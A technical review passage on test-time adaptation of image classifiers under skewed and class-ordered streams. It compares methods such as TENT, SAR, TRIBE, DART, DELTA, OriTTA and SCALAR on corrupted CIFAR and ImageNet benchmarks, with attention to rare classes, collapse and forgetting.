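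Experimenters skew these sets in two ways. Some change only the order, so the classes arrive in runs. They usually draw the class shares for each stretch of the stream from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter controls how mixed the stretch is. A value near zero fills the stretch with one or two classes. The class totals stay equal, so stream accuracy equals class-balanced accuracy, and there are no tail classes to examine.

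Other tests make some classes rare by deleting pictures. Their imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. In the usual design for ten classes, a ratio of 100 gives the largest class 40 per cent of the stream and the three smallest about 2 per cent combined. A model that misses every picture in those three classes loses only about 2 percentage points of accuracy on the stream.

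### Settings tuned on the wrong stream

In 2022, Boudiaf and colleagues tested whether the settings of an adaptation method, such as its learning rate, carry over from one kind of stream to another. They built 12 scenarios by combining three versions of ImageNet, two of them corrupted, with equal or skewed class shares and with shuffled or grouped pictures. Grouped streams kept pictures with the same corruption together or, in the uncorrupted version, pictures of the same class. They tuned TENT, the entropy-minimising method, on each scenario and ran it on all 12. In the worst case, it scored 66 points below the frozen model. The damage was greatest on grouped streams and on those with skewed shares. A deployed system can't avoid this by tuning on its own stream, because tuning requires labels.

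Boudiaf and colleagues next took the settings with the best average over the 12 scenarios and applied them to seven new scenarios. On the ResNet-50 used for tuning, TENT averaged 49.7 per cent and the frozen model 52.1. On another ResNet-50 release, trained with only minor differences, TENT averaged 28.5 per cent and the frozen model 53.4.

Their remedy, LAME, is the batch-by-batch correction of output probabilities mentioned earlier. Let q_ik be the network's probability that picture i shows class k, and let w_ij measure how similar the features of pictures i and j are. LAME looks for adjusted probabilities z_ik that stay close to the network's own but give similar pictures similar answers. It repeats the update

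z_ik ∝ q_ik · exp(Σ_j w_ij z_jk)

until the values settle. Suppose the network gives a picture a probability of 0.55 for badger and 0.45 for deer. The picture has three neighbours in the batch, each with a similarity of 1 and a deer probability of 0.9. One update raises the picture's own deer probability to 0.90. In a run of deer, this corrects a mistake, but if the picture shows the only badger in the batch, it creates one.

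LAME beat the frozen model by an average of 6.7 points on the streams that arrived in runs. On shuffled streams with equal class shares it did not help, and at worst it lost about half a point. These are overall accuracies, which cannot show what happened to rare classes. *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation* (Su, Xu and Jia, 2023) measured both overall and class-balanced accuracy for LAME on a CIFAR-100-C stream with runs and an imbalance ratio of 100. LAME raised overall accuracy from 52.5 to 55.9 per cent but lowered class-balanced accuracy from 54.1 to 53.4, so the common classes gained and some of the rarer ones lost.

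Later tests disagree about how dependable LAME is. In *DELTA* (Zhao, Chen and Xia, 2023), it beat the frozen model on class-ordered streams from both CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. In *BP-TTA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), it beat the frozen model on CIFAR-10-C, scoring 71.5 per cent against 56.5, but did far worse than the frozen model on CIFAR-100-C (24.2 against 53.6) and ImageNet-C (5.0 against 18.1). The cause of the reversal is unclear, because the 2026 streams had purer runs, which ought to suit LAME.

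### Ordered classes and the normalisation layer

Boudiaf and colleagues concluded that correcting outputs was safer than updating the network. Later work found that the risk of updating depends heavily on the network's normalisation layers. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended SAR, their 2023 method, and tested both versions on ImageNet-C. In the hardest test, the pictures arrived one class at a time, 100 from each class. The table gives the average accuracy over the 15 corruptions. Layer normalisation, like group normalisation, computes its statistics separately for each picture.

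| Network | Normalisation | Frozen | TENT | SAR (2023) | SAR² (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Batch | 18.0% | 2.1% | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | Group | 30.6% | 22.0% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| Vision transformer | Layer | 29.9% | 47.3% | 58.0% | 64.6% |

TENT nearly destroyed the batch-normalised network's accuracy but improved the transformer's by 17 points on average. The transformer still failed in some cases, scoring 1.4 per cent on one type of noise. The group-normalised ResNet also collapsed on some corruptions when Niu and colleagues shuffled the stream, so class order was not the only cause. The gradients grew sharply just before a collapse, then fell almost to zero as the network assigned every picture to one class.

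SAR tries to keep such large gradients from steering the network. It takes four steps with each batch:

1. It computes the entropy of every prediction and discards pictures above a threshold, 0.4 times the maximum possible entropy. In one test, about a quarter of the pictures passed.
2. It computes the gradient g for the remaining pictures and moves the adjustable parameters a short distance uphill, by ρg/‖g‖ with ρ = 0.05.
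3. It computes the gradient again at that point and applies it to the original parameters. This favours flat regions, where one bad update changes the entropy little.
4. It tracks the average entropy and restores the original parameters if the average becomes abnormally small, because a collapsed network is very confident.

The filter makes no allowance for class. If the network is unsure about every badger, badgers contribute nothing to the updates.

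SAR² adds two penalties, which it computes from a stored average feature vector for each predicted class. One penalises correlations between different features. The other takes the midpoint of all the class averages and passes it to the classifier, which ought to be undecided there. If p_c is the probability it gives to class c and K is the number of classes, the penalty is

I = log K + Σ p_c log p_c.

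This is zero when all the probabilities are equal and log K when the classifier is certain of one class. SAR² thus discourages a general preference for deer without requiring each species to appear in a tenth of the pictures.

SAR² improved on SAR most when the network adapted to all 15 corruptions in turn without a reset. On the group-normalised ResNet, SAR averaged 27.4 per cent accuracy, less than the frozen model, and SAR² averaged 49.3 per cent.

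All these streams have equal class totals, so they test how models handle runs of one class, not rare classes. Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, ran SAR on a version of CIFAR-10-C with an imbalance ratio of 100. SAR scored 68.2 per cent, and the frozen model scored 71.4 per cent. However, they used a batch-normalised network, a kind that Niu and colleagues advise against.

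### Recomputed statistics hurt the common classes

Jang and Chung use four classes of points in a plane to explain the damage from batch normalisation. The class averages are at (d, βd), (−d, βd), (d, −βd) and (−d, −βd), with β greater than 1. Each class's points scatter around its average with standard deviation σ. When the four classes are equally common, the best classifier uses the two axes as its boundaries. At test time, every point moves by the same amount Δ, which represents a change such as fog, and the class shares become p, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 − p. The adapting model then subtracts the average of the test points, as batch normalisation would.

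With equal shares, the average of the test points is Δ, so the subtraction removes the fog exactly. If p is above 1/4, the average is

Δ + (2p − 1/2) · (d, βd),

and subtracting it also moves every class away from the corner of the most common class. Take d = 1, β = 2, σ = 1 and p = 0.4. The centre of the common class moves from (1, 2) to (0.7, 1.4), closer to both boundaries, and its accuracy falls from 82 to 70 per cent. The centre of the rarest class moves from (−1, −2) to (−1.3, −2.6), and its accuracy rises from 82 to 90 per cent. About 22 per cent of the common class's points now land in the nearest neighbouring class and only 2 per cent in the farthest.

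On real images, too, accuracy fell most in the common classes, and the model mainly confused similar classes, such as aeroplanes with ships or cats with dogs. Recomputing the statistics therefore harms the common classes, whereas the drift from entropy minimisation favours them. Both effects may occur at once in an adapting model.

Su and colleagues report stream and class-balanced accuracy side by side, so readers can see which classes lose accuracy. Their test streams combined runs of the same class with an overall class imbalance, and each method adapted through all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C in turn. NOTE, a 2022 method by Gong and colleagues, combines a class-balanced memory with a modified normalisation layer. TRIBE is Su and colleagues' own method.

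| Method | Equal class totals | Ratio of 200: stream accuracy | Ratio of 200: class-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 56.5% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Recomputed batch statistics | 24.8% | 29.9% | 52.7% |
| TENT | 14.0% | 30.9% | 46.6% |
| LAME | 60.5% | 62.5% | 57.4% |
| NOTE | 68.9% | 54.6% | 68.8% |
| TRIBE | 83.9% | 80.8% | 76.0% |

With recomputed statistics, stream accuracy is 23 points lower than class-balanced accuracy, so most of the mistakes are on common classes. NOTE shows a similar gap. Its class-balanced accuracy hardly changes when the stream becomes imbalanced, but its stream accuracy drops below that of the frozen model. An evaluator who looked at only one of these metrics could call NOTE a clear success or a failure, depending on the metric.

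TRIBE replaces the ordinary batch average with a balanced one. For each channel, it keeps a separate running mean μ_k and variance σ_k² for every class k, and updates them from the pictures that the network assigns to that class. It then gives every class equal weight:

μ = (1/K) Σ μ_k and σ² = (1/K) Σ [σ_k² + (μ − μ_k)²].

In the earlier example of a channel that responds to antlers, ordinary normalisation of a batch of 99 deer and one badger put the deer near 0 and the badger at −3.7. If the stored means are 6 for deer and 2 for badgers, each with a variance of 1, the balanced mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.2. The deer then get about +0.9 and the badger −0.9, whatever their shares of the batch. These values are close to the +1 and −1 that the later layers were trained on.

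The rest of TRIBE trains the network on its own confident pseudo-labels while a frozen "anchor" copy restrains it. The anchor has the original parameters but uses the balanced statistics, and the loss penalises any difference between its predictions and those of the adapting network. Su and colleagues removed these parts one at a time on CIFAR-10-C with an imbalance ratio of 100:

| Version | Stream accuracy | Class-balanced accuracy |
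|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Balanced statistics only | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Balanced statistics and pseudo-label training | 63.4% | 34.1% |
| Both, with the anchor | 80.5% | 75.3% |

Without the anchor, pseudo-label training still beat the frozen model by 5 points in stream accuracy, but class-balanced accuracy fell by 22 points. This is the clearest case in these tests of adaptation raising accuracy on the whole stream while lowering it on many classes. Su and colleagues suggest that the model adapted too closely to each corruption in turn. The anchor corrected this because the frozen model was still reasonably accurate. Even with the anchor, TRIBE's class-balanced accuracy was 8 points lower at a ratio of 200 than on the balanced stream.

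### Learning the correction before deployment

The confusions that Jang and Chung found were similar under different corruptions and depended mainly on the class mix. They therefore developed DART, a method that learns to reverse the confusions before the model is deployed. This training step requires the labelled training data, which test-time adaptation usually assumes is unavailable.

DART draws batches with many different class mixes from the training set and passes them through the network, recomputing the batch statistics. A small second network takes each batch's average predicted probabilities and a measure of how confident the predictions are. It outputs a matrix W and a vector b, which turn the original scores f(x) into f(x)W + b. DART trains this second network using the labels of the training images. For balanced batches, an extra penalty keeps W close to the identity matrix and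 b close to zero, so that DART changes good predictions very little. After deployment, the second network needs only the predictions.

The average prediction is not enough to detect a skew. On streams in class order, it moved away from equal class shares as the skew grew, but moved back towards them when one class filled almost the whole batch. The statistics were then so distorted that the network's confidence was low on all predictions. This low confidence reveals the skew, and adding the confidence measure improved accuracy by 3 to 7 points.

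On CIFAR-10-C with an imbalance ratio of 100, DART raised the accuracy of a network with recomputed statistics from 67.0 to 85.1 per cent, and that of a network adapted with TENT from 70.4 to 88.2 per cent. The frozen model scored 71.4 per cent. These are overall accuracies, and the head classes had lost the most before DART was applied, so their recovery could account for most of the gain. The averages do not show whether DART also helped the smallest classes.

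DART was less effective with many classes, so Jang and Chung built a version for larger problems that estimates how severe the skew is and corrects the predictions only if it is severe. On class-ordered CIFAR-100-C, with the dominant class 50,000 times as likely as any other, this version scored 49.1 per cent, compared with 41.5 for the frozen model and 9.3 for the adapted network without correction. On ImageNet-C at the strongest skew, the correction raised the adapted network's score from 3.4 to 8.2 per cent, but the frozen model scored 18.1, so it would be better not to adapt this network on such a stream.

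### Giving rare predictions more weight

Zhao and colleagues tested runs and rarity separately, measuring class-balanced accuracy. On CIFAR-100-C, TENT scored 68.7 per cent when the stream was shuffled and balanced, and 67.7 when it was shuffled but the largest class was ten times as common as the smallest. They explain that a moderate imbalance in a shuffled stream changes the batch statistics very little. When they kept the class totals equal but put the classes in strong runs, TENT scored 33.7. The frozen model scored about 53.5 in all three tests.

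Their method, DELTA, reweights the loss so that common predictions count for less. It keeps an estimate z_k of how often the network predicts each class k, starting from equal shares. When a batch arrives, DELTA:

1. gives each picture a weight of 1/(z_k + ε), where k is its predicted class and ε is again a tiny constant;
2. rescales the weights so that they average one;
3. multiplies each picture's entropy by its weight and updates the network;
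4. updates z as a moving average of the predicted probabilities.

Suppose z is 0.9 for deer and 0.1 for badgers, and a batch contains nine predicted deer and one predicted badger. The badger gets nine times the weight of each deer, so the two species have equal total weight in the loss.

DELTA also stabilises the batch statistics with moving averages. When Zhao and colleagues simply replaced TENT's batch statistics with moving averages, its accuracy on a shuffled, balanced stream fell from 68.5 to 21.8 per cent, because the gradient no longer accounted for the normalisation and the parameters could grow without limit. To avoid this, DELTA keeps the batch statistics in the gradient calculation and then rescales the result to match the moving averages.

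Most of the improvement came from the stabilised statistics. On a CIFAR-100-C stream with moderate runs, TENT scored 49.7 per cent. Reweighting alone raised this to 50.6, stabilised statistics alone to 67.4, and the two together to 68.5. On ImageNet-C, reweighting added about 2 points in most tests and did better than several other ways of countering the skew. One of these adjusted the logits by the estimated class shares, and Zhao and colleagues suspect it failed because the estimates were poor.

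The main tests used imbalance ratios of at most 20. When Jang and Chung later ran DELTA on CIFAR-10-C with a ratio of 100, its overall accuracy was 70.4 per cent, slightly below the frozen model. Adding DART raised it to 87.6 per cent. DELTA's weights depend on the predicted classes, so this gain suggests that wrong pseudo-labels had been distorting those weights.

### Balancing a memory

Another approach is to adapt the model on a small memory of recent pictures whose classes are more balanced than the stream's. NOTE does this by keeping a random sample of pictures for each predicted class. In Su and colleagues' tests, NOTE worked with ten classes but not with a hundred. On CIFAR-100-C with equal class totals, it scored 26.2 per cent, while the frozen model scored 53.6 per cent.

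Alhuwaider and colleagues separated the memory from the rest of each method so they could combine any memory with any way of updating. They used CIFAR-10-C streams with runs and reported overall accuracy. The table shows the accuracy when a network recomputed its batch statistics from the memory and changed nothing else. The frozen model scored 56.5 per cent.

| Memory | 32 pictures | 64 pictures |
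|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Random sample of the stream | 50.5% | 64.9% |
| Latest pictures | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| NOTE's class-balanced sample | 72.5% | 76.6% |
| Class-balanced and diverse (GoTTA) | 76.1% | 76.5% |

Their own proposal, GoTTA, also requires the pictures within each predicted class to differ from one another. When the places for a class are full, the best-performing version finds the stored picture whose predicted probabilities are closest to those of the new one. It keeps one of the two, preferring recent pictures and confident predictions, and it rejects near-duplicates. This helped when the memory held 32 pictures, but not when it held 64.

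Keeping just the latest pictures worked about as well as NOTE's balanced sample, so these results give little support to the idea that class balance is what makes a memory useful, at least when every class is equally common over the whole stream. TENT collapsed even with cleaner batches, scoring between 12 and 20 per cent with every memory tested.

Huang and colleagues' method, BP-TTA, balances the current batch instead of relying on the memory alone. For a batch of 64 pictures and ten classes, the target is about six pictures per class. If the network predicts more than six deer, BP-TTA keeps the six with the most confident predictions. If it predicts only two badgers, BP-TTA takes four more from the memory, repeating the most confident one if the memory has too few. A second component keeps an average feature vector, or prototype, for each class and pulls the features of confidently classified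 pictures towards the prototype of their predicted class.

The frozen network scored 56.5 per cent on CIFAR-10-C. Balanced batches alone raised this to 74.4 and the full method raised it to 78.2, but the prototypes alone lowered it to 49.1. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to skewed batches, which corrupt the prototypes unless the batches are balanced first. The full method also beat the frozen network on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C.

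These figures are average accuracies on streams with runs, and they don't measure accuracy on rare classes separately. Huang and colleagues left TRIBE out of their comparison. Su and colleagues had tested it in 2023 on CIFAR-10-C with the same type of network, batch size and strength of runs, and it scored 83.9 per cent. TRIBE may therefore still be the more accurate method on CIFAR-10-C, but the comparison is rough. The frozen model and TENT scored about the same in both studies, whereas LAME scored 11 points higher in the later one.

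### Classes that the network never predicts

NOTE, DELTA, TRIBE and BP-TTA use pseudo-labels to decide which pictures belong to a rare class, so they can balance only the classes that the network still predicts. Suppose fog makes the network label every badger as a boar. NOTE and BP-TTA then store no pictures as badgers, and BP-TTA has none to repeat. DELTA gives the badgers the same low weight as boars, which are common, and its update makes the network more certain that they are boars. TRIBE mixes the badgers' features into its boar statistics.

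Corrupted images can make a network predict one class far too often. Zhao and colleagues counted a frozen network's predictions on CIFAR-100-C images with added noise, where each class had 100 pictures. The network predicted its most-predicted class at least 956 times. The average accuracies in these studies don't show how many classes the networks stop predicting altogether.

Two of the methods, TRIBE and DART, partly address this problem. On CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, where pseudo-labels are less reliable, TRIBE also updates each class's statistics with the average change over all classes. The badger statistics can therefore adjust to the fog even if the network predicts no badgers, but this update carries no information about which pictures show badgers. DART's matrix can raise the badger score using the scores of other classes, so it could in principle correct the prediction for a badger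 picture when the network ranked badger second. But DART learns from clean training pictures with unusual class mixes, and it cannot predict which species a particular fog will hide.

*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of the empty memory. Its method, OriTTA, creates a synthetic image of every class before deployment and stores the images in a memory with one place per class. To make each image, OriTTA starts from random pixels and changes them until the frozen network assigns them to that class with high confidence, so it needs no training data. It also uses the classifier's weights and the synthetic images to calculate a fixed target point for each class in feature space.

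As the stream arrives, OriTTA learns from a picture only if its features are already close to the target of the predicted class. After every 30 pictures, it takes up to 20 classes in turn from the memory and pulls the features of their stored pictures back towards their targets. With 1,000 classes, it returns to each class about once every 1,500 pictures, whether or not the class has appeared in the stream. Each stored picture's target depends on its place in the memory rather than on a new prediction, so the target stays the same even if the network drifts.

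OriTTA also uses this memory to test for collapse. From time to time, it reclassifies all the stored pictures and finds the largest share assigned to a single class. A network that hasn't collapsed should spread them widely, since each place in the memory belongs to a different class. If the share is too large, OriTTA restores the original parameters. This check does not depend directly on which animals have been passing the camera, whereas SAR's reset relies on unusually low entropy in the stream, which a long run of easy deer pictures might also produce.

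Hwang and colleagues fed the pictures to the network one at a time, either shuffled or in blocks of one class. OriTTA had the highest average accuracy in all 16 combinations of network, class order and whether the model was reset between corruptions. With a ResNet-50 on shuffled ImageNet-C, OriTTA scored 49.6 per cent, SAR 35.9 and TENT 24.1. OriTTA never collapsed in 100 runs on foggy pictures, while some recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of their runs. These averages do not report accuracy on rare classes separately, and putting classes in blocks tests long absences of a class rather than a low share of the whole stream.

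A synthetic badger helps the network keep responding to what it already recognised as a badger, but carries no information about what a real badger looks like in fog. OriTTA also replaces the synthetic picture as soon as it accepts a real one for that class. Its threshold is lenient, requiring only that the prediction's entropy be below 0.4 log K, which is 0.92 for ten classes. A prediction of 0.6 for badger, 0.3 for boar and 0.1 for deer has an entropy of 0.90 and would pass. If the picture actually shows a boar, OriTTA would store it as the badger picture and keep pulling its features towards the badger target until another accepted picture replaced it.

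## Controlled tests without labels: long streams and missing classes

Classes can be missing for much longer than they were in those tests. Two studies from 2026 ran adapting models on long streams in which most classes were rare or missing, and also tested them on pictures from outside the stream.

### Nine tenths of the classes missing

Weerasinghe and colleagues built streams from only 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-C, in equal shares. They repeated pictures until each stream had 150,000, three times the usual number. As each method adapted the network, they repeatedly tested it on separate pictures from all 1,000 classes. Their main score is the average accuracy on these tests over the whole run. They also report how far the peak accuracy exceeded that average, as a percentage of the average.

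TENT raised the average accuracy of a batch-normalised ResNet-50 from 18.0 per cent when frozen to 23.7 per cent, even though nine tenths of the tested classes never appeared in the stream. But TENT's accuracy peaked and then fell. Over the 15 corruptions, the peak was on average 64 per cent above the mean for the run. On pictures with altered brightness, for example, TENT peaked at about 65 per cent and averaged 54, while the frozen model scored 59.

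TENT's average accuracy was below the frozen model's on five of the 15 corruptions. The published figures imply that its peak accuracy was above the frozen model's on all 15, so in those five cases TENT helped for a while and then lost more than it had gained. If accuracy is still falling when the stream ends, the average over the run also overstates the accuracy of the network that remains in service.

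Two tables in the paper give different corruption levels for these results, 5 in one and 3 in the other. Level 5 is almost certainly right. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), which introduced SAR, a frozen ResNet-50 of the same kind scored 18.0 per cent at level 5 and 39.7 per cent at level 3.

### Adjusting the logits by a running prior

Before computing the entropy, Weerasinghe and colleagues replace the logit z_c of each class c with

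z′_c = z_c + τ log π_c,

where π_c is an estimate of the class's current share of the stream and τ, normally 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. The estimate starts with equal shares. For each batch, the method:

1. counts the pictures n_c that the network assigns to each class, using the original logits;
2. takes square roots and rescales them to sum to one, so that π_batch,c = √n_c / Σ_k √n_k;
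3. updates the running estimate, π ← απ + (1 − α)π_batch, with α = 0.1.

Suppose the network labels a batch of 64 pictures as 49 deer, 9 boar, 4 badgers, 1 fox and 1 hare. The square roots of these counts are 7, 3, 2, 1 and 1, so the batch estimate for deer is 7/14, or 0.50, although deer make up 77 per cent of the predictions. The estimate for lynx is zero. Each new batch has a weight of 0.9, so every batch without a predicted lynx cuts the running share of lynxes to a tenth of its previous value. After a few such batches, the adjusted probability of lynx is practically zero, and the entropy no longer pushes the lynx logit down directly.

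The adjustment also weakens the push towards common classes. If the network gives a deer picture a probability of 0.88 for deer and 0.12 for badger, and the running shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the adjusted probability of deer is 0.985. Because the adjusted probabilities are close to 0 and 1, the entropy gradient on the difference between the two logits shrinks from 0.21 to 0.06. Weerasinghe and colleagues give another explanation for moderate skews, in which the added log π_c term opposes the drift, but in their formula the term has a minus sign and increases the dominant class's lead.

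A rare class that is still present gets less protection. If a picture's original badger probability is 0.88, the same running shares (0.9 for deer and 0.1 for badger) reduce it to 0.45, and entropy minimisation then pushes the picture towards deer. Because of the square roots, the shares only become this uneven when the model predicts 81 deer for every badger. The experiments could not reveal this weakness because all the classes in the stream were equally common.

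The table gives the results on ImageNet-C. CoTTA is a teacher–student method. EATA is a 2022 variant of TENT that learns only from pictures for which its predictions are confident and differ enough from its recent ones.

| Method | Accuracy on all classes | With adjustment | Peak above average | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0% | – | – | – |
| CoTTA | 17.8% | 29.7% | 48.5% | 4.1% |
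| TENT | 23.7% | 34.4% | 64.2% | 4.7% |
| EATA | 25.9% | 29.4% | 22.7% | 17.0% |
| SAR | 32.6% | 34.5% | 9.2% | 5.4% |

These averages also limit what the accuracy on the 900 missing classes could have been. If the 100 present classes supplied no more than a tenth of the test pictures, they contributed at most 10 percentage points to each average. Adjusted TENT must then have recognised at least 27 per cent of the pictures from missing classes, while the frozen model recognised at most 20 per cent. So adapting on 100 classes improved recognition of classes missing from the stream, presumably because noise and blur affect many classes in similar ways. For unadjusted TENT, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 15 per cent, so its accuracy on the missing classes may have risen or fallen.

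The result also depends on how the method estimates the prior. In their supplement, Weerasinghe and colleagues replaced the counts with an average of the predicted probabilities, and TENT's accuracy fell from 34.4 to 28.5 per cent. They explain that the averaged probabilities understate how dominant the frequent classes are. A slower running estimate, with a larger α, also gave worse results.

The benefits were smaller elsewhere. On DomainNet-126, where a network trained on photographs had to classify sketches, paintings and clip art, the adjustment raised TENT's accuracy from 54.5 to 55.0 per cent. In a test on CIFAR-100-C with only one of the 100 classes in the stream, it raised TENT's accuracy from 62.1 to 64.0 per cent.

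With a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, the adjustment raised TENT's average accuracy from 57.1 to 59.7 per cent. The entire gain came from glass blur, where accuracy rose from 9 to 55 per cent. On fog, TENT scored 0.1 per cent without the adjustment and 0.2 per cent with it, while EATA's accuracy fell from 51 to 23 per cent with the adjustment. The running prior is computed from the network's own predictions, so if the network collapses, the prior can collapse with it. The stability score does not reveal this failure. Adjusted TENT gets a perfect score of zero on fog because a network that collapses at once has a peak accuracy equal to its average.

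### Rebalancing the recent pseudo-labels

Amar and Lindenbaum track collapse by the *effective number of classes* that a model predicts. They average the predicted probabilities over a window of recent pictures to get p̄_c for each class c, and compute

C_eff = exp(−Σ p̄_c log p̄_c).

C_eff is 10 if ten species have equal average probabilities, 2.6 if deer and boar have 0.45 each and badgers have 0.1, and 1 if the network predicts only deer with full confidence. The measure needs no labels, but a low value can be correct when few species pass the camera. In the reported experiments, error tended to rise as C_eff fell.

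The network's features can also give early signs of collapse. When Niu and colleagues adapted a group-normalised ResNet to the most severe noise, its general bias toward certain classes grew quickly during the early updates. Correlations between its features stayed flat while accuracy was still improving, then rose sharply as the network collapsed. At noise level 3, where adaptation worked, both measures stayed stable.

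SCALAR, the method of Amar and Lindenbaum, tries to stop the range of predicted classes from narrowing. It changes the pseudo-labels so that their class totals match a chosen target. Its basic form uses a teacher and a student network, and the student sees an altered copy of each picture. SCALAR stores the teacher's logits for the latest 1,024 pictures and arranges their probabilities in a table with one row per picture and one column per class. It then applies *Sinkhorn scaling*:

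1. It rescales each row to sum to one.
2. It multiplies each column by whatever number brings its total to the target. With equal shares, the target is the number of pictures divided by the number of classes.
3. It repeats these two steps five times and then rescales the rows once more.

Suppose the window has four pictures with deer probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the remaining probability for each is badger. The columns add up to 3.2 for deer and 0.8 for badger, while a uniform target requires 2 each. The first column step therefore multiplies the deer values by 0.625 and the badger values by 2.5. After several rounds, the deer probabilities settle at about 0.65, 0.65, 0.46 and 0.24, so the top label of the last two pictures changes to badger. This corrects two mistakes if those pictures show badgers, but creates two if all four show deer.

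The student learns from these balanced labels and the teacher's original ones, weighted equally. SCALAR also sharpens the probabilities before balancing them by dividing the logits by 0.1. Sharpening without balancing did not prevent collapse.

The window has to be long enough for the number of classes. On the standard, balanced ImageNet-C stream, the teacher–student method had an error of 38.1 per cent without SCALAR and 36.1 per cent with SCALAR and a window of 1,024 pictures. When the window held 512 pictures, fewer than the number of classes, the error was 38.2 per cent.

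### How fast the model updates

Amar and Lindenbaum built a skewed stream in which each corruption had 50 head classes with 100 pictures each and 950 tail classes with one each. The head classes supplied 84 per cent of the pictures and changed with every corruption. Over one corruption, a perfect classifier's predictions would have an effective number of about 124 classes, so a fall from 1,000 to that level would not be a sign of trouble.

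They ran the teacher–student method on this stream at three speeds. The fast setting had 20 times the learning rate of the slow one, and its teacher also followed the student more quickly. Each cell below gives the error on the stream, then the error on clean pictures after it, which measures forgetting. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Pseudo-labels | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
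| Not balanced | 47.5% / 17.4% | 48.3% / 25.2% | 86.8% / 76.4% |
| Balanced to equal shares | 49.1% / 17.3% | 42.9% / 18.2% | 48.1% / 21.1% |
| Balanced to the true shares | 48.2% / 17.1% | 42.5% / 17.7% | 46.1% / 22.2% |

The skew was the same in every column, but the damage depended on the update speed. Without balancing, moving from slow to medium updates raised the stream error by less than one point and the clean error by almost eight. Someone monitoring only stream accuracy would hardly have noticed the forgetting. At the fast setting, two of the three unbalanced runs collapsed, which Amar and Lindenbaum define as a clean error above 95 per cent. No balanced run collapsed.

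At the slow setting, balancing to equal shares slightly raised the stream error. The suggested explanation is that the extra constraint interferes with adaptation that is already stable. Balancing to the true shares also gave a slightly higher error than no balancing, which would mean that a wrong target isn't the whole explanation. However, this difference of 0.7 points is no larger than the usual variation between runs.

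High confidence did not indicate that the fast, unbalanced model was working. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 with SCALAR.

A high learning rate can cause collapse even when the labels are not skewed. On the standard ImageNet-C stream, TENT collapsed in all three runs at 320 times its best learning rate and in all three at 600 times, though both settings are extreme. Adding SCALAR prevented every collapse, but at the highest rate the clean error was 43.3 per cent, compared with 30.9 per cent at the best rate. A network can therefore forget a good deal without meeting the definition of collapse.

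The test with the most repetitions used EATA on a stream where the number of head classes and the strength of the skew also varied. At a learning rate chosen for stability, EATA did not collapse in any of three runs, and SCALAR lowered its stream error from 50.8 to 49.6 per cent. At 60 times that rate, EATA collapsed in four of eight runs without SCALAR and in none of eight with it.

### The same 50 classes for five passes

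Amar and Lindenbaum also tested streams in which the same 50 classes dominated throughout. They ran EATA through all 15 corruptions five times without a reset, for about 446,000 pictures. The other 950 classes supplied one picture each per corruption in one version and were absent in another. The fast updates used six times the learning rate of the cautious ones.

| Stream and updates | Method | Error, pass 1 | Error, pass 5 | Final clean error | Collapsed runs |
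|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 classes rare, fast | EATA | 58.1% | 78.6% | 52.3% | 1 of 3 |
| | With equal shares | 49.3% | 48.7% | 21.5% | 0 of 3 |
| | With true shares | 47.9% | 43.3% | 21.4% | 0 of 3 |
| 950 classes absent, cautious | EATA | 51.2% | 44.2% | 18.3% | 0 of 2 |
| | With equal shares | 51.6% | 48.7% | 17.6% | 0 of 2 |
| | With true shares | 51.8% | 42.6% | 17.4% | 0 of 2 |
| 950 classes absent, fast | EATA | 70.7% | 76.9% | 64.1% | 1 of 2 |
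| | With equal shares | 50.0% | 52.9% | 22.2% | 0 of 2 |
| | With true shares | 54.6% | 37.3% | 20.6% | 0 of 2 |

When the 950 classes were rare, EATA's average error over three runs rose from 58.1 per cent to 78.6 per cent in the fifth pass. One run collapsed and raised that last average, but even if its error was 100 per cent, the other two must have averaged at least 68 per cent. The final clean error of those two runs must have averaged between 28 and 31 per cent.

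With 950 classes absent and cautious updates, EATA's error on the 50 classes present fell by seven points. Its final clean error was 18.3 per cent. Slow updates on the earlier skewed stream probably changed the network very little, and they left a clean error of 17.4 per cent. The two figures are close, so there is little sign of general forgetting. A network can therefore specialise in the classes that are present without losing much of its average accuracy on the others.

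One of two runs on the same stream with fast updates collapsed. The other must have ended with a clean error between 28 and 33 per cent, well above the 18.3 per cent after cautious updates. The absence of 950 classes was therefore not enough by itself to cause severe forgetting, and the speed of the updates also mattered.

This conclusion depends on which classes the clean test covered, which Amar and Lindenbaum do not specify. Clean errors were similar whether 950 classes were rare or absent in the stream, which suggests but does not confirm that the test covered all 1,000. If it covered only the 50 classes in the stream, it could not show whether the model forgot the absent ones.

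Even a test on all 1,000 classes can miss the loss of a few. If the network stopped recognising nine classes, including the lynx, the average error would rise by less than one percentage point. The test pictures are also clean, so they do not show whether the network can still recognise an absent class in fog.

Some of the seven-point improvement may come from repeated updates on the same pictures and might not carry over to new ones. ImageNet-C has only 50 pictures of each class for each corruption, and five passes reuse them. Weerasinghe and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate test pictures. Each result with absent classes is also an average of only two runs, too few to estimate reliably how often a method collapses.

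All the EATA runs left out the penalty on changing parameters that were important to the original network. This penalty is designed to limit forgetting, so the full method might have forgotten less. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* notes that the penalty needs about 2,000 pictures collected before adaptation.

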